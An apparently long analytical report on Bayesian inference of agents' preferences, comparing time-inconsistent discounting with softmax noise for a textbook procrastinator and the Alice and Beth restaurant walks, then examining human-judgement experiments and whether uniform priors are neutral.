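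The textbook doesn't report marginal likelihoods. Unless attributed to the textbook, the figures in the rest of this section are approximate hand calculations from its code and priors. As a check, the same method gives 0.006 and 0.22 for two predictions that the textbook puts at 0.005 and around 0.2.

For discounting, most of the marginal likelihood comes from the four fitting pairs. At α = 100 and α = 1000 they give the observed sequence a probability close to 1, and these two values of α have half the prior between them. Their contribution is

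$$\frac{4}{32} \times 0.5 \approx 0.063$$

Agents with α = 10 add about 0.006 to the marginal likelihood of discounting. They make mistakes fairly often, but some still have a decent chance of producing the sequence. For example, the chance is 37% when k = 4 and R = 6. The two noisiest settings add about 0.001 more, which brings the marginal likelihood to about 0.070.

The noise explanation assumes no discounting (k = 0). An agent with a reward of 8 would gain about 7 by doing the work now, but it knows that it will probably do the work later if it waits, so it loses little by waiting again. At α = 1 the expected loss from waiting is about 0.18, and the agent waits with a probability of about 0.45. At the last chance waiting would lose the whole reward, so the agent works with a probability above 0.99. The whole sequence, including all eight waits, has a probability of about 0.0019 for this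 agent, which is about the highest for any undiscounted agent on the grid.

Less noisy agents are far less likely to produce this sequence. At α = 10, the agent has only about a 22% chance of waiting on most days, so the probability of the whole sequence is a few in a million. At α = 100, the sequence is practically impossible. Only α = 0.1 and α = 1, which together have 30% of the prior, contribute much to the marginal likelihood. Without discounting, the marginal likelihood is about 0.0005.

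The Bayes factor is therefore about 140 to 1 for discounting, whereas the five-choice walk favoured noise. In MacKay's terms, the best discounter makes the sequence about 500 times as probable as the best undiscounted agent does. The Occam factor is 0.07 for discounting and about 0.26 for noise, so the penalty for needing particular values reduces discounting's advantage by less than a factor of four. Discounting still needs quite specific values, but its fitting region holds several times more of the prior than the 2% in the toy example, and the eight unlikely waits lower the sequence's probability under noise more than the five coin flips did.

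Some of the 140 comes from how the textbook sets up the comparison. Its model without discounting puts 70% of the prior on agents too careful to have produced these data, and a defender of the noise explanation could object that nobody who proposes noise has such agents in mind. The objection is fair, but discounting still wins by about 60 to 1 if noise means k = 0 with α at 0.1 or 1, discounting means k above 0 with α at 10 or more, and the α values keep their relative weights within each group.

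Discounting also wins under any prior on the two explanations that isn't heavily weighted against it. The uniform prior on k favours discounting four to one, which makes the posterior odds about 560 to 1. An observer who began with even odds would end at 140 to 1. To end up undecided after seeing the work done, an observer would have to start out more than 99% sure that the agent doesn't discount.

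### While the agent has only waited

The comparison looks quite different on the day before the agent does the work. For each day, the textbook infers how likely the agent is to do the work at the last chance if it hasn't done so by then.

With the Optimal model, the answer after eight waits is 0.005. The observer is almost certain that the reward isn't worth the work to the agent. Only one reward value on the grid, 0.5, is that low, and its prior probability is 1/8. This rises to only about 39% after one wait, because the agent might still be a noisy one that wants the reward, but to above 99% after eight. A careful agent that doesn't care about the task would almost certainly wait each time, while a noisy agent would wait with a probability of about half, so repeated waits make the noisy explanation very unlikely.

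The paper notes that this conclusion clashes with everyday intuition. If someone has put off a task until now, most people wouldn't confidently rule out that they'll do it at the last minute. Under the Possibly Discounting model, the probability that they will is around 0.2.

Counting agents shows where the 0.2 comes from. If we leave noise aside, there are 40 pairs of k and R, including those with k = 0, and 16 of them wait eight times:

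| Agents that wait eight times | Number of pairs | At the last chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward is below the cost of work (R = 0.5, any k) | 5 | wait |
| The reward is above the cost, but too small once discounted | 7 | wait |
| Discounters in the fitting region | 4 | work |

All 16 have the same prior probability and fit the eight waits equally well, so the probability that the agent will work is 4/16, or 0.25. Including the noisier agents lowers this to about 0.22.

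At this point, agents who will never do the work are about three times as probable as a procrastinator who eventually will. Some of those agents don't want the reward at all. Others would consider it worth the effort without discounting, but they discount so steeply that it never seems worth working for, even on the last day. The textbook describes this second group as too lazy to do the work. An observer who wants to know what the agent values should distinguish the two groups, because an agent who does nothing may still value the reward at 5.

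If an agent rarely makes mistakes, only its first wait helps distinguish between the pairs. The 16 pairs that lead such an agent to wait on the first day also lead it to wait on every day up to the last chance, so the next seven waits don't help an observer tell which of the 16 is right or predict whether a careful agent will do the work. Those waits are evidence only against noise in the agent's choices.

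The one-fifth prior on "no discounting" also affects the result. After the eight waits, the marginal likelihood is about 0.30 with discounting and 0.088 without it, a Bayes factor of 3.4, which is barely above the lowest category on Kass and Raftery's scale. But an observer who started out 80% sure that the agent discounts is now 93% sure, after seeing only what an indifferent person would do. Starting from even odds, the observer would be 77% sure. The list of discount rates matters much more at this stage than after the agent has done the work.

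### What the last day changes

When the agent works, the observer can rule out all 12 pairs under which a careful agent would have waited. The explanation that had been most probable now has almost no probability, and the observer has to choose between noise and the four procrastinators.

An observer with the Optimal model can't explain the agent's behaviour as procrastination. According to the textbook, this observer abruptly concludes that the agent is extremely noisy and values the reward much more than it dislikes the work. In this report's calculation, the expected value of α falls from about 460 to below 1, and the expected reward jumps from about 0.5 to 4.8.

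That 4.8 is only slightly above the prior mean of R, which was 4.4, so it shouldn't be read as a discovery that the agent wants the reward quite a lot. Very noisy agents behave in much the same way whatever they want. Once the observer attributes the behaviour to noise, the behaviour carries hardly any information about the reward, and the observer mostly returns to the prior. The observer was confident and wrong about what the agent wanted before the work was done, and now knows almost nothing about it.

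With the Possibly Discounting model, the expected value of α barely changes for practical purposes, from about 500 to 570. The expected reward rises from 2.9 to 6.2, and the expected discount rate ends up near 3.5. The observer's prior already includes procrastinators, so the observer only has to rule out those who wouldn't have done the task. The textbook considers the higher reward plausible here, which seems right, since someone who does a costly task at the last possible moment presumably wants the reward.

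The estimate of the discount rate is less reliable. Three of the four fitting pairs have k = 4, the highest value on the grid, and the observer might well have inferred an even higher rate if the grid had included higher rates and rewards.

### Running it again with other priors

The textbook's ranges are meant to make a teaching example run quickly, and nothing in it suggests that rewards must stop at 8. Extending the list of rewards to 80, with everything else unchanged, gives ten times as many reward values. None of the new values fits a careful discounter, because the reward must be below 8.875 when k is at most 4. The marginal likelihood of discounting therefore falls by about a factor of ten.

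| Prior | Discounting | No discounting | Bayes factor for discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The textbook's | 0.070 | 0.0005 | about 140 |
| Rewards up to 80 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | about 10 |
| Discount rates of 0.5 and 1 only | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | about 1.2 |

The Bayes factor falls more than tenfold because the wider range helps the noise explanation a little. At α = 0.1 and a reward of 8, the agent is so noisy that it takes even its last chance only about two-thirds of the time. At a reward of 80, it takes that chance almost every time. Its choices on earlier days are still close to coin flips, because a bigger reward doesn't increase the penalty for waiting a day. The probability of the whole sequence rises from 0.0019 to 0.0036.

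The evidence still favours discounting after this change, and 10 to 1 still counts as positive evidence. If rewards could go up to 800 instead, with discount rates still stopping at 4, the marginal likelihood of discounting would fall by another factor of ten, and the two explanations would be roughly equally well supported.

However, the prediction before the last day hardly changes. With rewards up to 80, an observer who has seen eight waits still gives last-minute work a probability of about 0.22. The same 16 careful pairs wait, and each has a tenth of its old prior probability, so their proportions are unchanged. The range of rewards greatly affects the choice between discounting and noise but has very little effect on the choice between a procrastinator and someone who doesn't care, because noise can explain the waiting at any reward in the range, while the other two explanations work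 only for small rewards.

But wide ranges don't always count against discounting, because the fitting region can grow with them. If the observer treats both parameters as continuous and widens both ranges tenfold, so that k runs uniformly from 0 to 40 and R from 0 to 80, the fitting region holds about 24% of the prior, up from 14%. For large values, the region is roughly the wedge where R lies between k and 2k, which keeps the same share of the prior when both ranges grow by the same factor. Few people would consider k = 40 plausible, since it means valuing something a day away at about a fortieth of its immediate value.

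### How impatient does a procrastinator have to be?

Restricting the discount rates to 0.5 and 1 lowers the Bayes factor more than widening the rewards does, to about 1.2. No careful discounter fits the behaviour any longer, and noisy discounters fit it hardly better than noisy agents who don't discount. If the observer also allows k = 0, the probability of last-minute work after eight waits is about 0.005, the same as with the Optimal model, because the prior doesn't allow a strong enough bias.

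A discount rate of k = 1 is already high, since it halves the value of a reward a day away. An observer could reasonably use a prior that rules out anyone more impatient than this, and would then find the textbook's procrastinator no easier to explain with discounting than without it. The result of 140 to 1 in favour of discounting depends on the prior including agents for whom a day's delay removes two-thirds or four-fifths of a reward's value. This dependence on the range of discount rates seems a bigger weakness than the dependence on the range of rewards, where even a tenfold change left discounting ahead.

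The threshold isn't a fact about procrastination in general, though. It comes from the cost of waiting, which the textbook fixes at a tenth of the cost of the work. If each wait costs c and the agent waits N times before working, the same derivation gives

$$k > (N+1)\,c + \frac{c}{k}$$

With N = 8 and c = 0.1, the discount rate k has to be above 1. If a day's wait cost 0.01, a rate above about 0.15 would be enough, meaning that a day's delay would need to remove only about 13% of a reward's value. With no cost of waiting, any positive discount rate would be enough for some reward. A longer deadline raises the required rate. An agent with a thirty-day deadline would wait 28 times, and at a cost of 0.1 per wait it would need a discount rate of about 2.9.

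Intuitively, a mildly impatient person will put off a task if they lose almost nothing by each day's delay, but only a very impatient person will do so if the daily loss is noticeable. An observer who isn't sure how much the agent loses by waiting should put a prior on that loss too. This would add another dimension to the fitting region, and could raise or lower the marginal likelihood of discounting, depending on how much probability the prior gave to small losses.

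Even then, the spacing of the rewards in the grid would matter. At a cost of 0.01 and k = 1, a careful agent waits and then works if its reward is between about 2.1 and 3.0. A reward of 2.5 would fit, but the textbook's list skips from 2 to 3, and neither of those fits. With the discount rates capped at 1, an observer using this grid would find no careful procrastinators and might wrongly blame the theory.

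### An explanation that isn't on the list

In the textbook's model, the reward and the costs don't depend on whether the agent's day is busy or free. Real people have both kinds of day, and someone who doesn't discount might sensibly put off a task until a convenient one. As the deadline approaches, fewer days remain, so this person becomes less choosy and finally does the task even on a busy day.

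Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider an agent whose net benefit from doing a task is drawn at random each period from the same distribution. The agent is a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, meaning it gives extra weight to the present and discounts the rest of the future exponentially. They prove that if the agent hasn't done the task yet, the probability that it does so in the current period rises towards the deadline.

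They also prove a converse, which is more troubling for anyone trying to infer a bias from procrastination. For any time preferences, and any data in which the completion probabilities never fall as the deadline approaches, some distribution of payoffs makes the data consistent with those preferences. An observer who knows nothing about how the payoffs vary therefore can't tell from the timing alone how much the agent discounts.

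Softmax noise doesn't cover the possibility that a person is waiting for a convenient day, although both explanations involve chance. A softmax agent that waits has made a small mistake, whereas waiting for a convenient day is not a mistake and benefits the person on average. The explanations also imply different preferences, because a person who is picking the right moment may want the reward a great deal.

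A rough calculation suggests that this rival could compete on the textbook's data. Suppose the agent works on the first convenient day, or at the last chance if none has come, and let b be the probability that any given day is inconvenient. The probability of eight waits followed by work is then b⁸, as long as the reward is worth the trouble even on an inconvenient day. With a uniform prior on b from 0 to 1, the average is

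$$\int_0^1 b^8\,db = \frac{1}{9} \approx 0.11$$

Discounting had a marginal likelihood of 0.07. The comparison overstates the new explanation's marginal likelihood, because it ignores that this explanation also needs a suitable reward and inconvenient days that are bad enough to skip but not bad enough to miss the deadline for. If half of the prior on the reward and the inconvenience met these conditions, the new explanation's marginal likelihood would be about 0.056, slightly below discounting's. Either way, the two would be close, and neither would be anywhere near 140 times as probable as the other.

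Data from actual procrastinators are similarly ambiguous. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, compared discounting with explanations such as waiting for more interesting tasks to turn up, and found several of them plausible. So the textbook's example gives good grounds for preferring discounting to softmax noise, if rates above 1 are credible, but much weaker grounds for concluding that the agent is biased at all.

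## Do people weigh these explanations as the model does?

Alice is fictional, so nobody can check whether she really gave in to temptation. Evans and colleagues therefore compared their model's inferences with people's judgements, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar settings. They ran the model on three sets of observations and then showed people similar ones.

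### What the model infers

The model infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is a Naive discounter who values the cafe slightly more than the donut.

The payoffs used earlier for Alice give an idea of how narrow this range is. Let v stand for the 20 that the vegetarian meal was worth a step after arrival, and keep the other payoffs fixed. With k = 1, Alice sets out for the cafe only if it looks better from the start than D1 does:

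$$-\frac{10}{8}+\frac{v}{9} > \frac{10}{5}-\frac{10}{6}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v > 14.25$$

At the corner, she turns off only if the donut looks better than the cafe:

$$-\frac{10}{4}+\frac{v}{5} < \frac{10}{2}-\frac{10}{3}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v < 20.8$$

Without discounting, the donut is worth 0 and the meal is worth v − 10, so Alice has to prefer the meal by between about 4 and 11. The limits depend on the discount rate:

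| k | v must exceed | v must be below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 24.9 |

The upper limit rises with k because a steep discounter gives in at the corner even when the cafe is a lot better.

In the model, explaining Beth's detour as a Sophisticated agent avoiding temptation requires a similar balance between utility and discount rate. If the cafe is worth too little, Beth would go straight for a donut, whatever her discount rate k. If it is worth a lot and k is low, she could safely walk past D2 and wouldn't need the detour.

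Evans and colleagues also ran the model on Beth's route in a case where the Noodle Shop was closed and the agent might not have known this. If the agent was confident that the shop was open, the route is most plausible when the agent likes noodles a lot. If the agent doubted that the shop was open, how much it likes noodles doesn't affect how plausible the route is.

### Two experiments on a single walk

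Experiment 1 had 120 participants in two groups, one shown Alice's walk and the other Beth's. Participants knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the restaurants, and they had already seen two episodes in which she took an efficient route to the Vegetarian Cafe. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice, the explanations were that the donut tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the cafe was too far. For Beth, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked the walk, and that she wanted to try the noodles. On average, participants rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth.

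The four options were the most frequent explanations from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. Random error wasn't among them, so participants couldn't choose between discounting and noise, the model's two explanations for Alice's behaviour. Wanting variety was an option, but the model can't represent it because an agent's utilities stay the same from one meal to the next.

Experiment 2 removed the earlier episodes and the assurance that the agent knew which restaurants were open. The two donut stores could now differ in quality, and in Beth's episode the Noodle Shop was closed. People wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted these into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". This time false beliefs and preferences were more common explanations than temptation.

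Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that the discounting explanations need, which is an example of the Occam factor. To see why temptation is at a disadvantage here, suppose the donut chain, the cafe and the Noodle Shop all have the same prior on their utilities. If we ignore distances, an agent who doesn't know about D1 will walk to D2 whenever it likes donuts best, which covers about a third of the prior. A tempted agent has to like the cafe best, which also covers about a third, but the cafe's lead must fall within the limits above too. Temptation therefore fits a smaller part of the prior.

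The two experiments suggest that evidence about an agent's utilities can change which explanation is preferred. If the earlier episodes show only that the cafe ranks first, then by the same symmetry argument they rule out two-thirds of the prior, so the share that fits temptation can at most triple. They also rule out nearly all of the prior that fits an explanation in which the agent wanted a donut all along. The earlier episodes therefore seem to help temptation mainly by making rival explanations less plausible.

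This wasn't a controlled comparison, though, because the experiments also differed in what the agent might know and whether the donut stores could differ, and the second asked for free-form answers instead of ratings. Any of these changes could have made people less likely to give temptation as an explanation. Telling people that the agent knows every restaurant by itself rules out the explanation that Alice hadn't heard of D1.

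### What the model's scores measure

The figure for Experiment 2 compares the share of people's answers in each category with the model's marginal likelihood of the walk under each property, rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. These scores aren't posterior probabilities, because they leave out each property's prior probability.

Including those priors could change the order. Suppose that not knowing about D1 had twice the marginal likelihood of being Naive. With a flat prior on the agent's belief, not knowing about D1 has a prior probability of 0.15. Being Naive has a prior probability of one third if the three agent types are equally probable. Multiplying gives 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 for not knowing and 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 for being Naive, so being Naive would be slightly more probable despite its lower marginal likelihood.

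The properties also overlap, because a Naive agent that doesn't know about D1 counts towards both scores. The scores measure how strongly the walk favours each property, so they aren't probabilities of competing explanations, even when rescaled to add up to 1. People who write an explanation may well be thinking about something else, such as how often diners overlook a shop. If their answers did match the scores, the experiment couldn't show whether they consider the properties equally common or are naming whatever the walk most strongly suggests.

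The match is fairly loose. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agree on the three highest-scoring categories for both walks. With only four categories, this only means they agree on which one comes last, and one of the four was "other". The samples are also too small to settle the order of the other three. If 30% of the 31 people who saw Alice's walk gave one kind of explanation, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

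The small number of "other" answers is more informative. That category would include remarks that the agent had taken a wrong turn, so its small size suggests that people seldom explained these walks as random error. This supports the paper's view that people look for systematic reasons behind inefficient behaviour.

### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In Experiment 3, fifty people saw the same agent in three episodes. It went to the donut chain twice and to the Vegetarian Cafe once, and the cafe visit was Beth's detour. People then answered a direct question about whether the agent preferred the cafe or the donuts.

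An observer who only counts visits would conclude that the agent prefers donuts. The model gives a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, because a Sophisticated agent who likes the cafe best might take a detour to avoid one donut store and still end up at another. If the model excludes time inconsistency, it infers a preference for donuts, treats the detour as noise, and makes very uncertain predictions about what the agent will do next.

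The 0.59 depends on the prior for noise. Evans and colleagues report that the figure rises as they make high noise less probable beforehand, though they don't say by how much. To see how this works, suppose that the probability of a preference for the cafe is 0.9 if the agent chooses reliably and 0.4 if it is very noisy. (These two numbers are invented for the illustration.) An overall probability of 0.59 then means that the observer considers the agent very noisy with a probability of 0.62:

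$$0.62 \times 0.4 + 0.38 \times 0.9 \approx 0.59$$

Halving the prior odds of high noise would lower that probability to 0.45 and raise the preference for the cafe to 0.68. Doubling them would lower the preference to 0.52. Quadrupling them would lower it to 0.47, and the observer would then think that the agent preferred donuts.

A uniform prior on α sets these odds implicitly, through the range chosen for α. If "very noisy" means an α below 1, a range from 0 to 10 gives high noise a prior probability of 10%, and a range from 0 to 100 gives it 1%. Widening the range of α therefore makes the discounting explanation more probable, whereas widening the range of utilities usually makes it less probable.

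Of the 50 people, 27 (54%) judged that the agent preferred the cafe, and 23 did not. The paper describes this as a majority that agrees with the model, and gives a 95% interval of 7 percentage points either way, which includes an even split. That interval also seems too narrow, since 7 points is about one standard error for a sample of 50. The usual 95% interval would run from about 40% to 68%.

The closeness of 54% to 59% doesn't mean much either, because 54% is a share of people and 59% is a degree of confidence. If all 50 people had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the cafe, and each had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have said the cafe.

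The result counts against the idea that people infer preferences by counting choices, since almost nobody would then have said the agent prefers the cafe. But people who were guessing would also have split about evenly. A control group that saw the same three meals on maps with nothing tempting along the way could have distinguished guessing from reasoning about temptation. If people reason about temptation, far fewer of that group should say the agent prefers the cafe.

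### Other studies of human observers

Later experiments with larger samples or more stimuli give better evidence that people infer preferences by reasoning backwards from a model of choice. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked 85 students to rank 47 choices between bags of candy or between sets of electric shocks. The students ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked candy X or could tolerate shock X. A softmax model with no fitted parameters predicted the average rankings with a rank correlation of 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks. A regression on ten surface features of the choices, such as the number of candies in the chosen bag, averaged only 0.77 and 0.69 on choices it hadn't been fitted to.

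Not all individuals followed the model. In the shock condition, a single surface feature predicted the rankings of 21 of the 39 participants better than the model did.

Jern and colleagues also tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. If someone always takes the best option, we learn nothing new from seeing them make the same choice a second time. Thirty people judged eight pairs of choices in which both sides would have been equally strong evidence if the chooser always took the best option. In every pair, they favoured the side that the softmax model predicted. So people seem to allow for something like noise, even though participants in Experiment 2 seldom mentioned random error. Jern and colleagues suggest that the randomness in their model can stand for hidden factors, such as calories or a wish for variety, which would reconcile the two findings.

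But their model covers only one kind of agent, without false beliefs or discounting, so the study, including its check on priors, is about estimating preferences within a single explanation. In that check, the researchers varied the mean of the model's prior on candy utilities from 0.5 to 24 and its standard deviation from 0.25 to 16, and the fit to the human rankings hardly changed. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues report a similar result for three- and four-year-olds in *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*. In the experiment they modelled, a puppet took five red discs from a box, and the children were more likely to give it another red disc if red discs had been rare in the box. The model fitted about equally well for any prior variance above 1.

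The width of a prior matters far more when people choose between explanations, so neither result shows that those choices would be equally stable. Both checks also varied the model's prior but not the observers' own expectations. Jern and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether those expectations affect people's inferences.

Some studies test how people learn another person's impatience. The other person is simulated, so the researchers know the true discount rate, which avoids the main weakness of the restaurant experiments. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, 27 people made choices for a partner whose discounting differed a lot from their own, and they quickly learned to choose accurately. Unlike people judging Alice, though, they got feedback after every choice.

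Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, ran a similar task with 738 people aged 14 to 24. In the model they fitted, a person's belief about someone else's discount rate lies between the rate the other's choices indicate and the person's own. This prior is far from uniform because it gives extra probability to rates near the person's own. They also found that the variability in people's own choices looked more like a discount rate that changes from one choice to the next than like random error in acting on a fixed rate. If so, some of what a softmax observer attributes to noise is variation in discounting.

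### Do people's own priors matter?

The clearest evidence that people weigh these explanations as the model does comes from research on punishment. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) had 358 people read about an imaginary society where an authority could punish an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", harshly, mildly or not at all. Before the authority responded, some versions of the story revealed how wrong the act was, some revealed whether the authority cared about justice, and some revealed neither.

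When people already believed the act was wrong, an authority who punished it seemed more motivated by justice than one who didn't, by an estimated 2.2 in the regression. When they believed the act wasn't wrong, punishing it made the authority seem less just, by about 1.5. People's confidence also mattered, as those who had learned that the act was somewhat wrong changed their minds about its wrongness less than those who had learned nothing. An inverse-planning model with a single set of parameters captured these effects.

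This study is a much better test of priors than comparing Experiments 1 and 2 of Evans and colleagues, because the researchers manipulated people's expectations directly and measured them before and after. It shows that people combine prior beliefs with observed actions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. But participants judged motives and wrongness by degrees, rather than deciding between a bias, an error and a false belief.

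People's priors can also be wrong. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people make and predict choices about how to split payoffs with a stranger, and used the predictions to estimate participants' initial beliefs about others. Participants correctly expected self-interest to dominate, but they thought others would mind being behind more than being ahead, when the people making the choices actually minded being ahead more.

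This is a problem for any study that uses human judges as its only standard of correctness. A model that agreed perfectly with these people's first impressions would share their mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding alternatives to human judgement as one of two priorities for further work. One alternative is to use agents whose preferences the researchers have set, as Stanley and colleagues did in another experiment. This approach can show whether an observer recovers the right preferences from the agents' choices, but not whether the agents make mistakes as people do.

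None of these studies changed how widely observers expected utilities to vary and then asked them to explain an inefficient choice. A simple experiment could do this with Alice's walk. One group could learn that nearly everyone in her town likes the vegetarian meal a little more than a donut, and another that this is true on average but tastes vary widely. If people apply an Occam penalty as the model does, the first group should mention temptation more often.

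## Is a uniform prior neutral, and what could replace it?

People in an experiment like that would learn from the story how much tastes vary. Observers without such information usually use uniform priors, which seem neutral because no value starts out more probable than another. But a prior that is uniform on the discount rate isn't uniform on other measures of impatience.

### Uniform over which variable?

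Another measure is the one-step weight w = 1/(1 + k), the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is one step away. k and w contain the same information because each determines the other. As k rises from 0 to 4, w falls from 1 to 0.2.

Suppose the observer wants the prior probability that k is above 1, meaning that a step's delay takes away more than half of a reward's value. If k is uniform from 0 to 4, the answer is 75%. If w is uniform over the same agents, k above 1 means w below 0.5, and the answer is

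$$\frac{0.5-0.2}{1-0.2} = 37.5\%$$

A third measure is log k, which is convenient when people's rates differ by factors of ten or more. A uniform prior on log k gives the same probability to rates between 0.01 and 0.1 as to rates between 0.1 and 1. It needs a lower limit on k, because log k goes to minus infinity as k approaches 0. If k runs from 0.01 to 4, the probability that k is above 1 is log 4 / log 400, or 23%. Reducing the lower limit to 0.001 gives 17%, and still lower limits bring the probability as close to zero as the observer likes.

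The choice of variable also affects the conclusion about the procrastinator. In the table, the prior on the reward stays uniform from 0 to 8 and only the prior on k changes. The Bayes factors are rough because the calculation includes only careful discounters (α of 100 or more) and holds the marginal likelihood without discounting at 0.0005.

| Uniform variable | Probability that k > 1 | Share of the prior that fits | Bayes factor for discounting |
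| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k, from 0 to 4 | 75% | 14% | 140 |
| w, from 0.2 to 1 | 37.5% | 5.0% | 50 |
| log k, with k from 0.01 to 4 | 23% | 3.4% | 34 |
| log k, with k from 0.001 to 4 | 17% | 2.5% | 25 |

Discounting wins in every row, but by a factor that varies almost sixfold. A change of that size in discounting's favour would reverse the result of the five-choice walk, where noise led by only 1.7 to 1. Switching between the priors on k and w can't change any region's prior probability by more than a factor of five, because neither density is ever more than five times the other in this range. Switching to the prior on log k has no such limit.

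It isn't always obvious which variable a prior is uniform on. The textbook's non-zero values for the discount rate k are 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each is double the one before, so giving them equal probability is a coarse version of a uniform prior on log k rather than on k.

Uniform priors on utilities have the same problem. If the utilities of the donut and the cafe have independent uniform priors from 0 to 10, the difference between them isn't uniform, because small differences can arise in more ways than large ones. The two utilities have a 19% chance of being within 1 of each other, compared with 10% under a uniform prior on the difference. Temptation can explain the behaviour only if the cafe is slightly better than the donut, so independent uniform priors favour that explanation more than a uniform prior on the difference would.

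### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference, which Keynes named, assigns equal probabilities to possibilities if we know of no reason to favour any of them. It works well for a die, but with continuous quantities the probabilities depend on which quantity we take to be uniform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If side length is uniform, half of the cubes have sides shorter than half a foot. Those same cubes have faces smaller than a quarter of a square foot, so they make up only a quarter of the output if face area is uniform, and an eighth if volume is uniform.

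The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the original version in the 1880s. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord starts at a fixed point on the circle and its direction is uniform, 1/2 if its midpoint is uniform along a radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the circle's area.

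The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle of indifference by requiring equivalent versions of a problem to have the same probabilities. For the chord problem, the answer had to stay the same if someone rotated, moved or enlarged the circle, and he arrived at 1/2. But *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) claims that all three classical answers follow from the same symmetries, depending on how one selects the chords. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with indifference. Jaynes also championed maximum entropy, a generalisation of the principle that picks the least informative distribution consistent with what we know. According to Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, it does no better on the chord problem.

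Nicholas Shackel concludes in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. His 2024 book of the same title ends by restricting the cases to which the principle applies. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026), a reply to Shackel, is more optimistic about indifference but concedes that it can't supply a notion of size until someone specifies the physical process that produces the chord.

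Choosing a uniform prior for the discount rate k requires deciding which differences in impatience are equally big, and Bayes' rule does not settle that. A uniform prior on k gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 the same probability as the interval from 1 to 1.1, while a uniform prior on log k gives the first interval about seven times the probability of the second.

Jaynes's approach does provide an argument for a uniform prior on log k. A discount rate k is a rate per unit of time, so 0.1 per day is the same as 0.7 per week. If an observer knows so little that the prior should look the same whether delays are in days or weeks, the density must be proportional to 1/k, which is a uniform prior on log k. A uniform prior on k from 0 to 4 doesn't meet this requirement, because 0 to 4 per day is 0 to 28 per week. But the invariant prior has no upper or lower limit on log k, so it is improper. Few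 observers are also that ignorant, since most could say whether a day or a year is a long time to wait for a meal.

The best case for uniform priors is that they are transparent, which they can be without being neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of the principle of indifference accuse it of extracting information from ignorance, and the table above suggests that they are right. But anyone who knows the variables and their limits can work out the fitting region's share of a uniform prior by measuring an area, as with the procrastinator. The prior is also easy to criticise, because a reader who finds rates above 1 absurd can lower the limit and recompute. If a more realistic prior comes from a large fitted model, the assumption that produced the verdict may be much harder to find.

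### Neutral about behaviour

An observer could instead try to be neutral about what the agent will do. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a uniform prior on rewards isn't neutral in this sense. The paper considers all reward functions that give each action in each state a reward between −1 and 1. It proves that in some environments, some policies (complete plans, with an action for every state) are optimal under a larger share of these reward functions than others.

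Suppose an agent can stop at restaurant A or walk on to a junction and choose between B and C. If the three restaurants' utilities have the same independent uniform prior, each restaurant is best with probability 1/3, so an agent who never makes mistakes walks on with probability 2/3. "Walk on, then choose B" and "walk on, then choose C" each have probability 1/3. The two policies that stop at A have probability 1/6 each, because they split the 1/3 probability that A is best according to which restaurant the agent would have chosen at the junction.

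Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the rewards' consequences, namely how much value the agent can obtain and how much worse any action can be than the best one. If the prior is uniform over all rewards within those limits, every deterministic policy has the same probability of being optimal. This prior depends on the environment and the model of choice, and they warn that the probabilities may not be equal in a different environment. They use the prior as a mathematical tool and don't assume that anyone's preferences follow it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) doesn't aim for neutrality and uses priors that favour rewards with a simple structure, meaning sparse or low-rank ones.

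Neutrality about behaviour makes sense for Lazzati and Metelli, who already have a model of choice and need to pick a reward, but it would be a bad way to choose between explanations. If the prior on discounters made all 32 sequences of five choices equally probable, discounting would have a marginal likelihood of 1/32 whatever the agent did. Coin-flipping has the same marginal likelihood, so no sequence could favour one explanation over the other. Discounting can gain support over coin-flipping only if its prior makes some sequences more probable than others.

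### Utility and noise share a scale

Softmax choices depend only on the product of α and utility, so the prior on that product is what matters. That prior isn't uniform even if α and utility have separate uniform priors.

Suppose that α is uniform from 0 to 10, and so is the gap in utility between two options. Their product can be anything from 0 to 100. For a fraction x of that range,

$$P\left(\frac{\text{product}}{100} < x\right) = x\,(1-\ln x)$$

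A third of the probability is in the bottom tenth of the product's range. The product has a 5.6% chance of being below 1, in which case the agent picks the worse option at least 27% of the time. A uniform prior on the product would give these very noisy agents a probability of 1%.

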